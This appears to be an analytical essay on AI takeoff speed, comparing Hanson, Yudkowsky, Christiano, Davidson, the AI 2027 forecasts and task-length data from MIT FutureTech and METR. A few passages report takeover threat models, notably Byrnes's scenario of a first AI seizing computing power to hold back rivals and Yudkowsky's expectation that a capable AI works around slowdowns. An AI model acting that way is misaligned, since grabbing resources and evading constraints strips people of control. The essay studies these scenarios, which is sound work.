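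Scott Alexander, in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), found the argument for a sudden takeoff convincing until he saw data that Katja Grace had collected for AI Impacts. In many fields, computers took decades to cross the human range. Chess programs, for example, took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best.

Alexander considers several explanations. Grace suggests that harmful mutations make people vary in ability, and that this variation is a poor guide to how hard it is to engineer a better mind, because breaking part of a machine is much easier than improving it. Another explanation is that programs were superhuman at some parts of a task and poor at others, so their overall performance stayed within the human range for a long time. A third is that the human range may really be wide. In one sample of 46 men, brain volume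 ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a difference of 450, compared with 550 between the smallest of those brains and the largest chimpanzee brains. Alexander treats brain size as a very weak proxy for intelligence.

The commenter who replied to Byrnes tried to estimate how much computing power it takes to cross the human range. For AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself, they estimated that ten times the computing power moved it two to four standard deviations up the distribution of human Go players. Going from a skilled player to far beyond the best human would then take 30 to 300 times the computing power, or three to five years if computing power grows by half an order of magnitude a year. The commenter expects a gain of only 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase when AI reaches the level of top humans in practice, which would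 stretch the time to about nine years. Both estimates are far longer than a one-day gap between AI matching the average person and AI matching Einstein.

A very narrow range of human ability would not make Hanson's distribution narrow, because the range compares different people at the same task, while his distribution compares different tasks. If the range were narrow, AI would go quickly from matching the worst worker at a job to matching the best, but some jobs could still be automated decades after others. The Econlib reader jb derived a tipping point by assuming that a single scale of ability governs all jobs, which Hanson denies.

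### The chain reaction

To explain returns on self-improvement, Yudkowsky describes the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the pile produced an average of k new neutrons by splitting atoms. A burst of neutrons dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Yudkowsky uses k to sort the possible outcomes for AI, though he says he does not intend an argument by analogy, since uranium atoms aren't intelligent.

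| Return on self-improvement | Yudkowsky's name | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| k below 1 | Fizzle | Each gain leads to a smaller one, and progress stalls |
| k slightly above 1 | Combustion | The whole economy speeds up, perhaps doubling every month to every year |
| k far above 1, with little delay | Explosion | One AI soon outgrows everything else |

Yudkowsky attributes the middle view roughly to Hanson. The case for a fizzle is that many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal gain in performance. Yudkowsky answers that human evolution needed neither exponentially larger brains nor exponentially more time.

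A small difference in k can greatly change the pile's behavior. With a steady outside source of neutrons, a pile below the threshold settles at about 1/(1 − k) neutrons for each one supplied. That is 100 when k is 0.99 and 1,000 when k is 0.999, but above 1 there is no ceiling. In the 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky used this to argue against the idea that slightly weaker AI must have only slightly weaker effects. The pile was almost critical an hour before it became critical, and it did nothing remarkable then. He expected the economy to grow at ordinary rates until a sufficiently powerful AI ended the world, partly because he thought regulation would keep weaker AI from transforming industry first.

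However, the Chicago pile also gave plenty of warning. As Fermi's team withdrew the control rod in stages, the neutron level rose and settled each time, and Fermi understood the physics well enough to predict correctly the step at which it would stop settling. Yudkowsky says that nobody understands intelligence that well, but anyone could have seen the levels rising on the instruments without understanding the physics.

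Delay matters as much as the threshold. With a k of 1.0006, the pile doubled its output only every two minutes because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged late. If every neutron had emerged immediately, the same k would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. Chip factories, physical experiments and long training runs could slow AI in the same way. Yudkowsky accepts that slow experiments might have this effect, but he expects a capable AI to look for ways around them.

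The comparison with a nuclear pile is weakest where it treats k as fixed. Neutrons all split uranium atoms in much the same way, but researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first. An AI's k could therefore start well above 1 and fall below 1 once the easy improvements were gone. Yudkowsky answers that human minds are so badly designed that the easy improvements should last well beyond the human level. That is a judgement about psychology, and the comparison provides no evidence for it.

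### Hanson's argument from firms

Hanson replies that corporations already use their abilities to become more capable, but they do so slowly, and none has taken over the world. He told Richard Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, that any ordinary corporation is "a superintelligence of sorts", far more capable than any one person. Investors already put money wherever improvement is cheapest, so returns on different kinds of investment tend to even out. Someone who expects one AI project to outgrow everyone else has to explain why it would find so much cheap improvement that the rest of the world had missed.

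In the Foom Debate, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to make better tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was the team led by Douglas Engelbart, inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help build better tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

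Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart's tools did too little to improve the minds that used them. A better text editor helps a programmer but doesn't change the programmer's brain. Firms are limited in the same way, since they can hire and train people but can't redesign them. This difference weakens the comparison with an AI that can rewrite its own code. Hanson replied that being able to change oneself does not bring the wisdom to do it well. He also pointed out that farming and industry had each sped up growth about as much as the arrival of humans had, though neither began with a redesign of the brain.

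Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether rivals could keep up. Hanson expects useful discoveries to spread between AI projects through trade, copying and shared standards, as they do between firms. Yudkowsky agrees that discoveries spread this way between countries, but notes that chimpanzees could not copy the genes that improved human brains. If AI projects are secretive and their designs incompatible, a lead of a few days could become impossible to close once the leader's progress accelerates. Such a lead would be harder to protect in Byrnes's scenario, because he expects that tens of thousands of people and groups could train the new AI once the method is known. He relies on the first system using its early advantage to seize more computing power and hold back the others.

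Hanson's argument is much stronger against one project getting far ahead of the rest of the world than against a sudden takeoff in general. A discovery that spread to every major developer within weeks could quickly enable AI to do most work without producing a single winner. The danger that worries Yudkowsky also doesn't depend entirely on speed. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares warn that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone, and an AI that took ten years to become superhuman could do that too.

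Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says this made his position less relevant as machine learning advanced much faster than brain copying. The argument from firms doesn't depend on that prediction, and Christiano has since argued for gradual change on other grounds.

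## The case for a continuous but fast takeoff

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues against a sudden takeoff. He reasons that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build an AI slightly below human level before anyone builds a human-level one. The weaker AI would still make the economy grow almost as fast as human-level AI would, and give its owners almost as much military power. Human-level AI would therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed.

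By the same reasoning, the worse version has a slightly worse predecessor of its own. This limits how much can change from one system to the next, but not how long each step takes. If the systems come a few months apart, the whole transition could be over in a year or two without a break in the trend.

Christiano agrees that some technologies have arrived with a jump, and names nuclear weapons as the biggest example. But physics gave good reasons to expect that jump, and he has not found equally good reasons to expect one in AI. If powerful AI can improve itself, weaker AI can too, only more slowly. A new method also tends to start out worse than the old one. When a lot of money is at stake, people usually notice the new method and invest in it well before it overtakes the old one, so observers see it catch up gradually.

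One critic replied that this depends on how broadly the field is defined. Many people were working on flight when the Wright brothers began, but most of that effort went into balloons and airships, and heavier-than-air flight was a small field. The method that leads to powerful AI could likewise come from a research area that few people are watching. Christiano thinks such surprises happen but account for a small share of technological progress.

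### The output test

Christiano proposed a test to make the disagreement measurable. A takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the usual rate, so even a slow takeoff would bring faster world economic growth than any in modern history.

Christiano meant the boundary to be beyond any historical precedent. AI Impacts checked it against estimates of past world output and found apparent precedents between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, when one doubling took less than a quarter as long as the one before. Christiano accepted the correction but doubted the figures, which rest largely on guesses about ancient populations.

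The LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* objects that AI could improve smoothly and still fail the test, because the test measures output. If AI's share of the economy starts very small and grows quickly, total output hardly changes until shortly before AI dominates the economy.

A reply to the post, evidently by Christiano, works through the simplest case, in which AI output is added to human output. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles within a year as AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from about 1% to 100% of human output. That nearly doubled the economy, and ordinary growth completed the doubling, so this takeoff barely counts as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output. AI has then added about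 12% to the economy in four years, so the takeoff counts as fast, although AI output follows a smooth exponential curve in both cases.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts Christiano's chance of a fast takeoff by this test at about a third. The later reply raises it to 40–50%, but puts nearly all of that probability on outcomes close to the boundary and less than 10% on a truly abrupt jump. According to the reply, people and AI will probably produce more together than they would separately, which would raise output earlier and slow the takeoff. Another commenter thought this effect was small enough to ignore.

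### Davidson's compute-centric model

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson estimated how long a continuous takeoff would last. He measured it from the point where AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point where it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised it. AI at the 20% mark could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output.

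The length of the takeoff is a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the increase in effective compute that developers need to train the more capable AI. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, but he finds anything from about one to eight plausible. According to Astral Codex Ten, the distribution in his model runs from one to nine and is densest near four.

Comparing human and chimpanzee brains suggests a short distance between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. Humans have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzees, which perhaps couldn't do 20% of our tasks even if evolution had prepared them for it. Training an AI model three times as large on three times as much data takes only about ten times as much computing. But AI is much better at some tasks than at others, which suggests a long distance. Its speed and memory may let it do a fifth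 of all tasks long before it can do the rest. Davidson notes that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, with methods that were far from able to automate everything.

The speed is the growth of effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = software efficiency × computing per dollar × dollars spent

The three quantities multiply, so their growth rates add when measured in orders of magnitude. Davidson first estimated how fast effective compute would grow without help from AI. In that estimate, it grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, then by about 0.4 once developers can no longer devote a rising share of the world's AI chips to one training run. The average is about 0.5, so four orders of magnitude take about eight years.

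He then simulated investment and research in more detail, with additional bottlenecks. In this simulation, covering the distance takes about 12 years with human effort alone and about five years when AI also does part of the research.

### How the feedback works in the model

By the time AI can automate 20% of tasks in the economy, Davidson expects it to have automated between 20% and 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research. He estimates that this would speed up AI progress by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. Faster progress leads to more automation, which speeds up progress again.

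Tasks that AI can't yet do hold this process back. Davidson represents them with a standard economic formula in which a parameter, ρ, sets how far plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. He uses −0.5, which means that it can do so only partly. In the simplest version of the formula, AI does a fraction f of the tasks in unlimited amounts and people divide their time among the others. Research effort then multiplies by

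(1 − f)^((1 − ρ)/ρ) = 1/(1 − f)³ when ρ = −0.5

Automating half of the tasks multiplies effort by eight, and automating 90% multiplies it by a thousand. If the remaining tasks were a complete bottleneck, the gains would be only twofold and tenfold. These figures are upper limits, because AI labour is limited and researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. With 20% of tasks automated (f = 0.2), the formula gives a factor of two, compared with Davidson's 1.3. In either version, most of the acceleration comes near the end, so an observer halfway through would have seen little of it.

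To allow for uncertainty, Davidson's team ran the simulation many times, drawing each parameter at random from a range of plausible values. The median takeoff took 2.9 years. This was shorter than five years partly because the distance can't be very large if human-level AI is easy to train, and partly because AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives Davidson's own probabilities, which take other considerations into account. Assuming human-level AI arrives by 2100, he puts about 10% on a takeoff of less than three months, 25% on less than a year, 50% on less than three years and 80% on less than ten. He calls these numbers "not robust".

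Davidson also expects AI to go from human level to far beyond people at nearly all cognitive tasks in less than a year. Astral Codex Ten quotes his rough calculation of why. If 20,000 good researchers now double software efficiency every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. If doubling is a hundred times harder by the time human-level AI exists, it will take four million researcher-years. A tenth of the computing power used to train such an AI could run perhaps 100 million copies of it. If they could all work in parallel, they would do four million years of research in about two weeks, and he rounds the time for the first doubling up to a month.

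Astral Codex Ten found that changing most of the model's settings moved the date of human-level AI but did not remove the acceleration. The acceleration is therefore fairly stable within the model, though it disappeared if adding researchers helped very little, if bottlenecks dominated completely, or under the model's built-in "conservative" settings. But Davidson assumes that capability rises continuously with effective compute and that no new kind of AI replaces the present one. His calculation shows that a takeoff without jumps can be very fast, but not whether jumps will occur.

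### The log-normal model with other numbers

Davidson's distance measures how widely task difficulty is spread, which Hanson's argument also depends on. Davidson does not assume a bell curve, but his distance is easy to convert into a standard deviation, σ. In a log-normal distribution, the points below which 20% and 99% of tasks lie are 3.17 standard deviations apart. (The share never quite reaches 100%, so 99% stands in for it.) If that distance is four orders of magnitude, σ is about 1.3. Distances of one and eight orders of magnitude give σ values of about 0.3 and 2.5.

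For comparison, take the spread of three orders of magnitude that served earlier as an example of Hanson's view.

| | Spread (σ) | Average rate of progress (g) | Time from 20% to 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide spread, human effort only | 3 | 0.33 a year | about 29 years |
| Davidson's spread, human effort only | 1.3 | 0.33 a year | 12 years |
| Davidson's spread, AI helping with research | 1.3 | 0.8 a year | 5 years |

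The narrower spread and the faster progress each shorten the passage by a factor of about 2.4. Someone who accepted Davidson's feedback but kept the wide spread would expect the passage to take around 12 years. That is fast by historical standards, but it would leave much more time for workers and governments to adjust. The comparison is approximate, because Hanson's scale measures the computing needed to do a job, while Davidson's measures the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do it.

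### One parameter from smooth to abrupt

Davidson and Yudkowsky both expect AI to speed up its own improvement. They differ on how suddenly this begins, and *Modelling Continuous Progress* reduces the difference to one parameter. The model builds on Bostrom's formula for the rate of improvement and can be written as

dI/dt = c·I + s·f(I)·I²

f(I) = 1/(1 + e^(−d(I − I\*)))

I is the system's intelligence, c is the effort people put in, and s is the strength of self-improvement. The first term alone gives exponential growth. In the second term, the system adds effort in proportion to its own intelligence, so growth depends on I squared. The function f is the fraction of its intelligence the system can use to improve itself. It rises from 0 to 1 along an S-curve centred on I\*, the intelligence of human-level AI.

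The parameter d sets how steep the S-curve is. If d is small, AI contributes a little to its own improvement long before it reaches I\*. If d is very large, f jumps from 0 to 1 at I\*, which is Bostrom's original scenario. The table gives the rate of improvement at four levels of intelligence, with c = 1, s = 5 and I\* = 3.

| Intelligence | No self-improvement | Gradual start (d = 0.5) | Abrupt start (d = 10) |
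|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 53.8 | 84.0 |

With an abrupt start, a system at level 2 improves no faster than it would without self-improvement, so there is no warning of what happens at level 3. With a gradual start, it already improves almost five times as fast. Neither curve slows down, because the equation leaves out diminishing returns. Once f is above zero, the squared term eventually dominates and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. The model therefore shows how takeoff could be smooth or abrupt if self-improvement works, but not whether self-improvement works. Setting s to 0.1 made takeoff much slower, even with an abrupt start.

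### *AI 2027* and the dispute over log-normal doubling times

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a fast and mostly continuous takeoff month by month. In their scenario, AI takes over all coding at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median forecasts were somewhat later.

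A quantitative forecast accompanied the scenario. One version starts when AI has mastered RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, and estimates how long each further doubling of ability then takes. The forecasters were very unsure, so they used a log-normal distribution with a 10% chance that a doubling takes less than half a month and a 10% chance that it takes more than 18 months. The median is three months, and the long right tail raises the mean to eight. Ten doublings would take two and a half years at the median, five months at the fast end of this range, and 15 years at the slow end.

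A reader objected that a log-normal distribution gives far too much probability to extremely short doubling times and so makes the whole forecast look faster. The reader proposed an inverse Gaussian distribution with the same mean and variance, another skewed distribution for positive quantities that is often used to model how long a drifting process takes to reach a given level. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, asked how much the choice mattered, since the two curves looked very similar when plotted.

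Lifland was right for most of the range. By the reader's later figures, the matching inverse Gaussian has the same two percentiles at 0.44 and 18.7 months, so it makes doubling times of under half a month slightly more likely than the log-normal does. The objection holds only in the extreme tail, where the chance of a doubling time of three days or less is about 0.7% under the log-normal and 0.03% under the inverse Gaussian.

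The reader then made a better objection, that the distribution was so wide that its uncertainty produced the fast outcomes. Any curve that allows doublings between half a month and 18 months will include some very fast takeoffs. The reader thought the forecasters had not justified the speed-up behind that range, and said a thinner fast tail would make the forecast more convincing.

### The successor model and its revisions

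In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which divides AI progress into three stages. AI first learns to do all of a company's coding. It then improves its "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, until it matches the best human researcher. In the last stage AI does all the research, and progress accelerates if its research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Otherwise, progress slows.

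With median settings, the date for an AI that outperforms the best human coders moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. About two of those five years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before that point, because the old model neglected diminishing returns and interpolated intermediate values incorrectly. A runaway takeoff is also less likely in the new model. Each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one in the old model, but takes 20% longer in the new model's median case when only research taste improves, although doublings still speed up in 38% of simulations.

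The new model has 33 parameters, many of them set by judgement. A simpler model from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has eight (*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, 2026). It reaches 99% automation of AI research in late 2032 without assuming that AI ever automates coding completely. The forecast of rapid progress in the early 2030s therefore doesn't depend on every detail of the larger model.

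The forecasts soon moved earlier again. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 because coding agents had improved faster than expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two ways to estimate the date, one from AI companies' revenue and one from how much AI speeds up their programmers, and moved the forecast slightly earlier.

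Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded their original scenario against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, to be 85% by mid-2025, but it was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above their prediction of $18 billion.

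Their worst score, 17% of the predicted pace, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo explained that they had overestimated how large the speed-up was at the beginning of 2025, and that it had since grown at roughly the expected rate. Another commenter objected that *AI 2027* is two stories, one of ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of a huge leap afterwards, and that success with the first is little evidence for the second. The objection applies to most of the scoring, since revenue and benchmark scores in 2025 would look much the same whether or not a leap followed. The speed-up of research is the main exception, because it is supposed to cause the leap.

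New evidence on that speed-up led to the latest revision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. All of them now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

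Much of this revision depends on one estimate at one company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other developers' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues tried to work out why their own model's predictions had been so far off, but reached no firm conclusion.

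## How widely the difficulty of human work is spread

Hanson inferred a wide spread of difficulty from the history of automation, and Davidson guessed at a gap of about four orders of magnitude, but neither measured the spread. Researchers have since collected a good deal of evidence on how difficulty varies between tasks, but they have mostly measured it in hours of human work, which is an unreliable proxy for computing power.

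### Jobs that use much of a brain

A commenter on Hanson's post about jobs thought Hanson had answered the wrong argument. The commenter wrote that the usual case for abrupt change depends on human jobs all needing broadly similar amounts of hardware, not on computing growing exponentially. Perception and motor control take up a large part of the brain, so if hardware limits automation, machines that fully match people at seeing and moving won't need much more hardware to do everything else.

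The commenter suggested that most jobs might use more than 1% of a human brain, which would put those jobs within two orders of magnitude of each other. Computing power would cover that range in about 13 years if it doubled every two years, and in four years if it grew by half an order of magnitude a year.

Hanson replied that the distribution could combine jobs that need far less than a whole brain, whose requirements vary widely, with jobs that need most of a brain, whose requirements are close together. He agreed that automation might suddenly speed up as computers approached the requirements of the second group, but guessed that most jobs belong to the first.

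Such a mixture would give little warning. Suppose, for example, that each group contains half of all jobs, and that the spread is three orders of magnitude in the wide group and half an order of magnitude in the narrow one. The median job in the narrow group needs a thousand times as much computing as the median job in the wide group, and computing grows by half an order of magnitude a year.

| Years from the middle of the narrow group | Share of all jobs within reach |
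|---|---|
| 12 before | 8% |
| 9 before | 15% |
| 6 before | 25% |
| 3 before | 35% |
| 1 before | 48% |
| 1 after | 86% |
| 3 after | 97% |

For nine years the share grows by about three percentage points a year, which is the steady automation Hanson describes. Later it grows by 38 points in two years. An economist with only the first nine years of data could not tell this mixture from a single wide distribution.

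The commenter gave two reasons to expect a clump ahead. Evolution was under pressure to keep brains small and energy-efficient, so a task that draws on all of a person's perception and coordination probably can't be done with much less hardware than people use. Displaced workers also move into whatever work remains, so even if few jobs need much of a brain today, most people could eventually hold jobs that do. The commenter put at least a 20% chance on many jobs using more than 5% of a brain, in which case a flurry of automation would last about a decade. That duration fits computing power that doubles every two years, which takes almost nine years to grow twentyfold. If computing power grew by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, the flurry would last about two years.

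Hanson saw no reason for so many jobs to sit right at the limit of human ability. He wrote that work needing more than a human brain doesn't get done, and that work needing much less is far below the limit. One answer in the comments was that harder jobs may also be more valuable, which would draw work towards that limit.

The commenter also conceded that a brain that evolved for something else may use far more hardware on a job than the job requires. Arithmetic is an extreme case. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, note that a computer adds two numbers in one operation, while a brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. The share of a brain that a job occupies is therefore an upper bound on the computing the job requires, and the true requirement may be many orders of magnitude lower. This supports Hanson's view for office work, much of which is recent,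 and the commenter's for walking, grasping and seeing, which evolution had a very long time to make efficient.

### Whether the tail ends

The economists Korinek and Suh built a model of the economy around the distribution that Hanson and the commenter disagreed about. They divide work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading a student's expression, and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. In their model, the complexity of tasks machines can handle grows exponentially. They then ask what happens to wages as machines approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as the ability to do every task that humans can.

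The answer depends on the far end of the distribution. In one version, task complexity follows a Pareto distribution, whose tail never ends. Each further order of magnitude of computing brings the same fraction of the remaining tasks within reach, so the share still left to people shrinks exponentially but never reaches zero:

share left to people = U₀ · e^(−λgt)

U₀ is the share at the start, g is the growth of computing, and λ describes how quickly tasks thin out along the logarithmic scale. A small λ means a thick tail. In the other version, complexity has an upper limit, since the human brain is finite, and machines reach the limit after T years:

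share left to people = U₀ · (1 − t/T)

Korinek and Suh use two values of T, 5 years and 20 years, because the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton estimated in 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away. They also simulate a mixture of the two distributions.

| Scenario | Distribution of tasks | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Endless tail, with machines taking over 1% of the remaining tasks a year | Grow at about 2% a year |
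| Baseline AGI | Upper limit, which machines reach in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | Upper limit, which machines reach in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks within quick reach, followed by an endless tail | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Wages collapse because the tasks complement each other. While people are scarce relative to machines, each automated task makes the remaining human work more valuable. As machines take over more tasks, workers crowd into those that remain, and at some point an extra worker adds no more than an extra unit of capital. Investment can postpone that point by making capital more plentiful. With the paper's parameters, capital grows by about 18% a year in the long run, so wages can keep rising under an endless tail of task difficulty as long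 as the share of tasks left to people shrinks more slowly than capital grows.

Wages collapse in both AGI scenarios even though machines take over human work at a steady rate, about two percentage points a year in the slower scenario and eight in the faster one.

Korinek and Suh don't consider a log-normal distribution, but their reasoning implies that even Hanson's wide one eventually leads to a collapse in wages, if the rest of their model holds. Although a log-normal tail never ends, it is thinner than a Pareto tail, so the share of tasks that machines can't yet do shrinks by a growing percentage each year. With a spread of three orders of magnitude and computing that grows by half an order of magnitude a year, that share shrinks by 13% a year when machines can do half of all tasks. The rate passes 18% a year when they can do about two-thirds.

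The model also bears on Hanson's observation that displaced workers have always found new jobs. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly recombine old tasks. Writing prompts for an AI system is a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, and reading and judging the result. If they are right, new occupations don't add harder tasks, and machines will be able to do many of them as soon as they appear. People may still choose to keep some work for themselves, and Korinek and Suh give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples.

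None of the four distributions comes from data. The economists chose them to match past growth or Hinton's forecast, so their results show what depends on the tail but not which tail is correct.

### Sixty thousand judgements by workers

The broadest measurements come from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study by the MIT FutureTech research group that contrasts two ways AI might advance. In a "crashing wave", models quickly go from almost always failing at a group of tasks to almost always succeeding. In a "rising tide", they improve gradually at nearly everything together.

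The researchers began with the 18,786 tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what each occupation involves. They kept the 63% for which a language model could save at least a tenth of the time. For each task they wrote realistic examples of about 150 words. Forty-one models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them in up to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9 without knowing that AI had written them. A score of 7 meant that a manager would accept the work without edits. The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 ratings.

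Across all models, 60% of answers were good enough to use without edits, 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Success rates ranged from 50% for legal tasks to 69% for installation, maintenance and repair tasks, although the study covered only the written part of such jobs.

Mertens and colleagues found that longer tasks were only slightly harder for the models. Each tenfold increase in the time a person would need lowered the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 0.27. At that rate, a model that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks would succeed on about 53% of ten-hour tasks. In roughly half of the occupational groups, length had no statistically detectable effect.

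Newer models did better on both short and long tasks. In mid-2024, the best models succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and by the third quarter of 2025 they succeeded on more than 70%. If that pace continues, Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88–97% on most of these tasks by 2030. They conclude that AI advances mainly as a rising tide, improving gradually across many tasks, and that governments have several years to prepare.

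### What a flat curve can and can't show

The flat curve does not clearly support Hanson, even though a gentle slope looks like a wide spread of difficulty. Log-odds fall by 4.4 as the success rate drops from 90% to 10%, so at 0.27 per tenfold increase in length, a task would have to become about 10^16 times longer to produce that drop. If a model succeeded on 90% of one-minute tasks, tasks with a 10% success rate would take a person more than 19 billion years. People's jobs contain far shorter tasks at which models nearly always fail, so something other than length must make those tasks hard.

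Mertens and colleagues' own derivation of the curve leads to the same conclusion. They suppose that a task consists of steps that depend on each other, and that a model fails at its first serious mistake. The slope is then how quickly the number of dependent steps grows with the length of the task, divided by how much the model's point of failure varies for other reasons. A flat slope could mean that long tasks have few extra dependent steps, or that other differences between tasks outweigh the effect of length. Neither explanation gives the spread of computing requirements in Hanson's model.

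The flat curve also explains the study's surprising finding that the length of task a model can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. When success barely depends on length, a small improvement in success rate corresponds to a huge increase in length. The rise in success rate from 60% to 70% over 15 months is equivalent to doing tasks about 43 times as long, or more than five doublings. Mertens and colleagues recognise the problem and prefer to measure progress by the success rate itself.

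That rate of change is better evidence on the question Hanson and his critics disagree about. If we treat the success rate as the share of tasks within reach and fit the log-normal model to it, the rise from 60% to 70% in 15 months implies that going from 10% to 90% would take about 12 years. The spread would be about 2.3 orders of magnitude if effective compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year, and 4.6 if it grew by a full order. Both are wider than the 1.3 that corresponds to Davidson's best guess.

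These numbers are rough, with errors in both directions. A success rate of 60% could mean that models reliably complete 60% of tasks, or that they complete every task 60% of the time. Raters also disagree about what a manager would accept, and this noise makes progress look slower and the spread wider than they really are. The selection of tasks has the opposite effect. The study leaves out purely physical work, and each example had to include all the information needed, so no model had to open files, use software or talk to colleagues over several days. Including that work would probably widen the spread.

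The data also stop with models from August 2025. Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound because they expect growth in computing to become harder to sustain. So far, however, METR has found faster progress at Anthropic, beginning in October 2025, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### Time horizons

METR also measures difficulty by length, but gets a much steeper curve. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the typical time of those who succeed as the length of each task. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and a program usually checks the result. METR fits a curve to each agent's success rate as tasks get longer, and the point where the curve crosses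 50% is the agent's time horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours, however long the agent itself works on them.

Horizons have grown exponentially, from about four minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 to about two hours and 17 minutes for its GPT-5. METR (2026) put the doubling time between 2019 and 2025 at about seven months. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time has fallen to roughly 3.6 months.

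Mertens and colleagues reanalysed METR's original data and found that the log-odds of success fell by 1.08 for each tenfold increase in task length, four times as steeply as in their own survey. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks hardly changed the slope. Errors in the workers' estimates of task length could flatten the survey's curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference.

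| | MIT FutureTech survey | METR's software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in log-odds per tenfold increase in length | 0.27 | 1.08 |
| Tenfold steps between 90% and 10% success | 16 | 4 |
| Doubling time of feasible length | 2.7 months | 3.6 months |
| Time for a typical task to go from 10% to 90% success | 12 years | 4 years |

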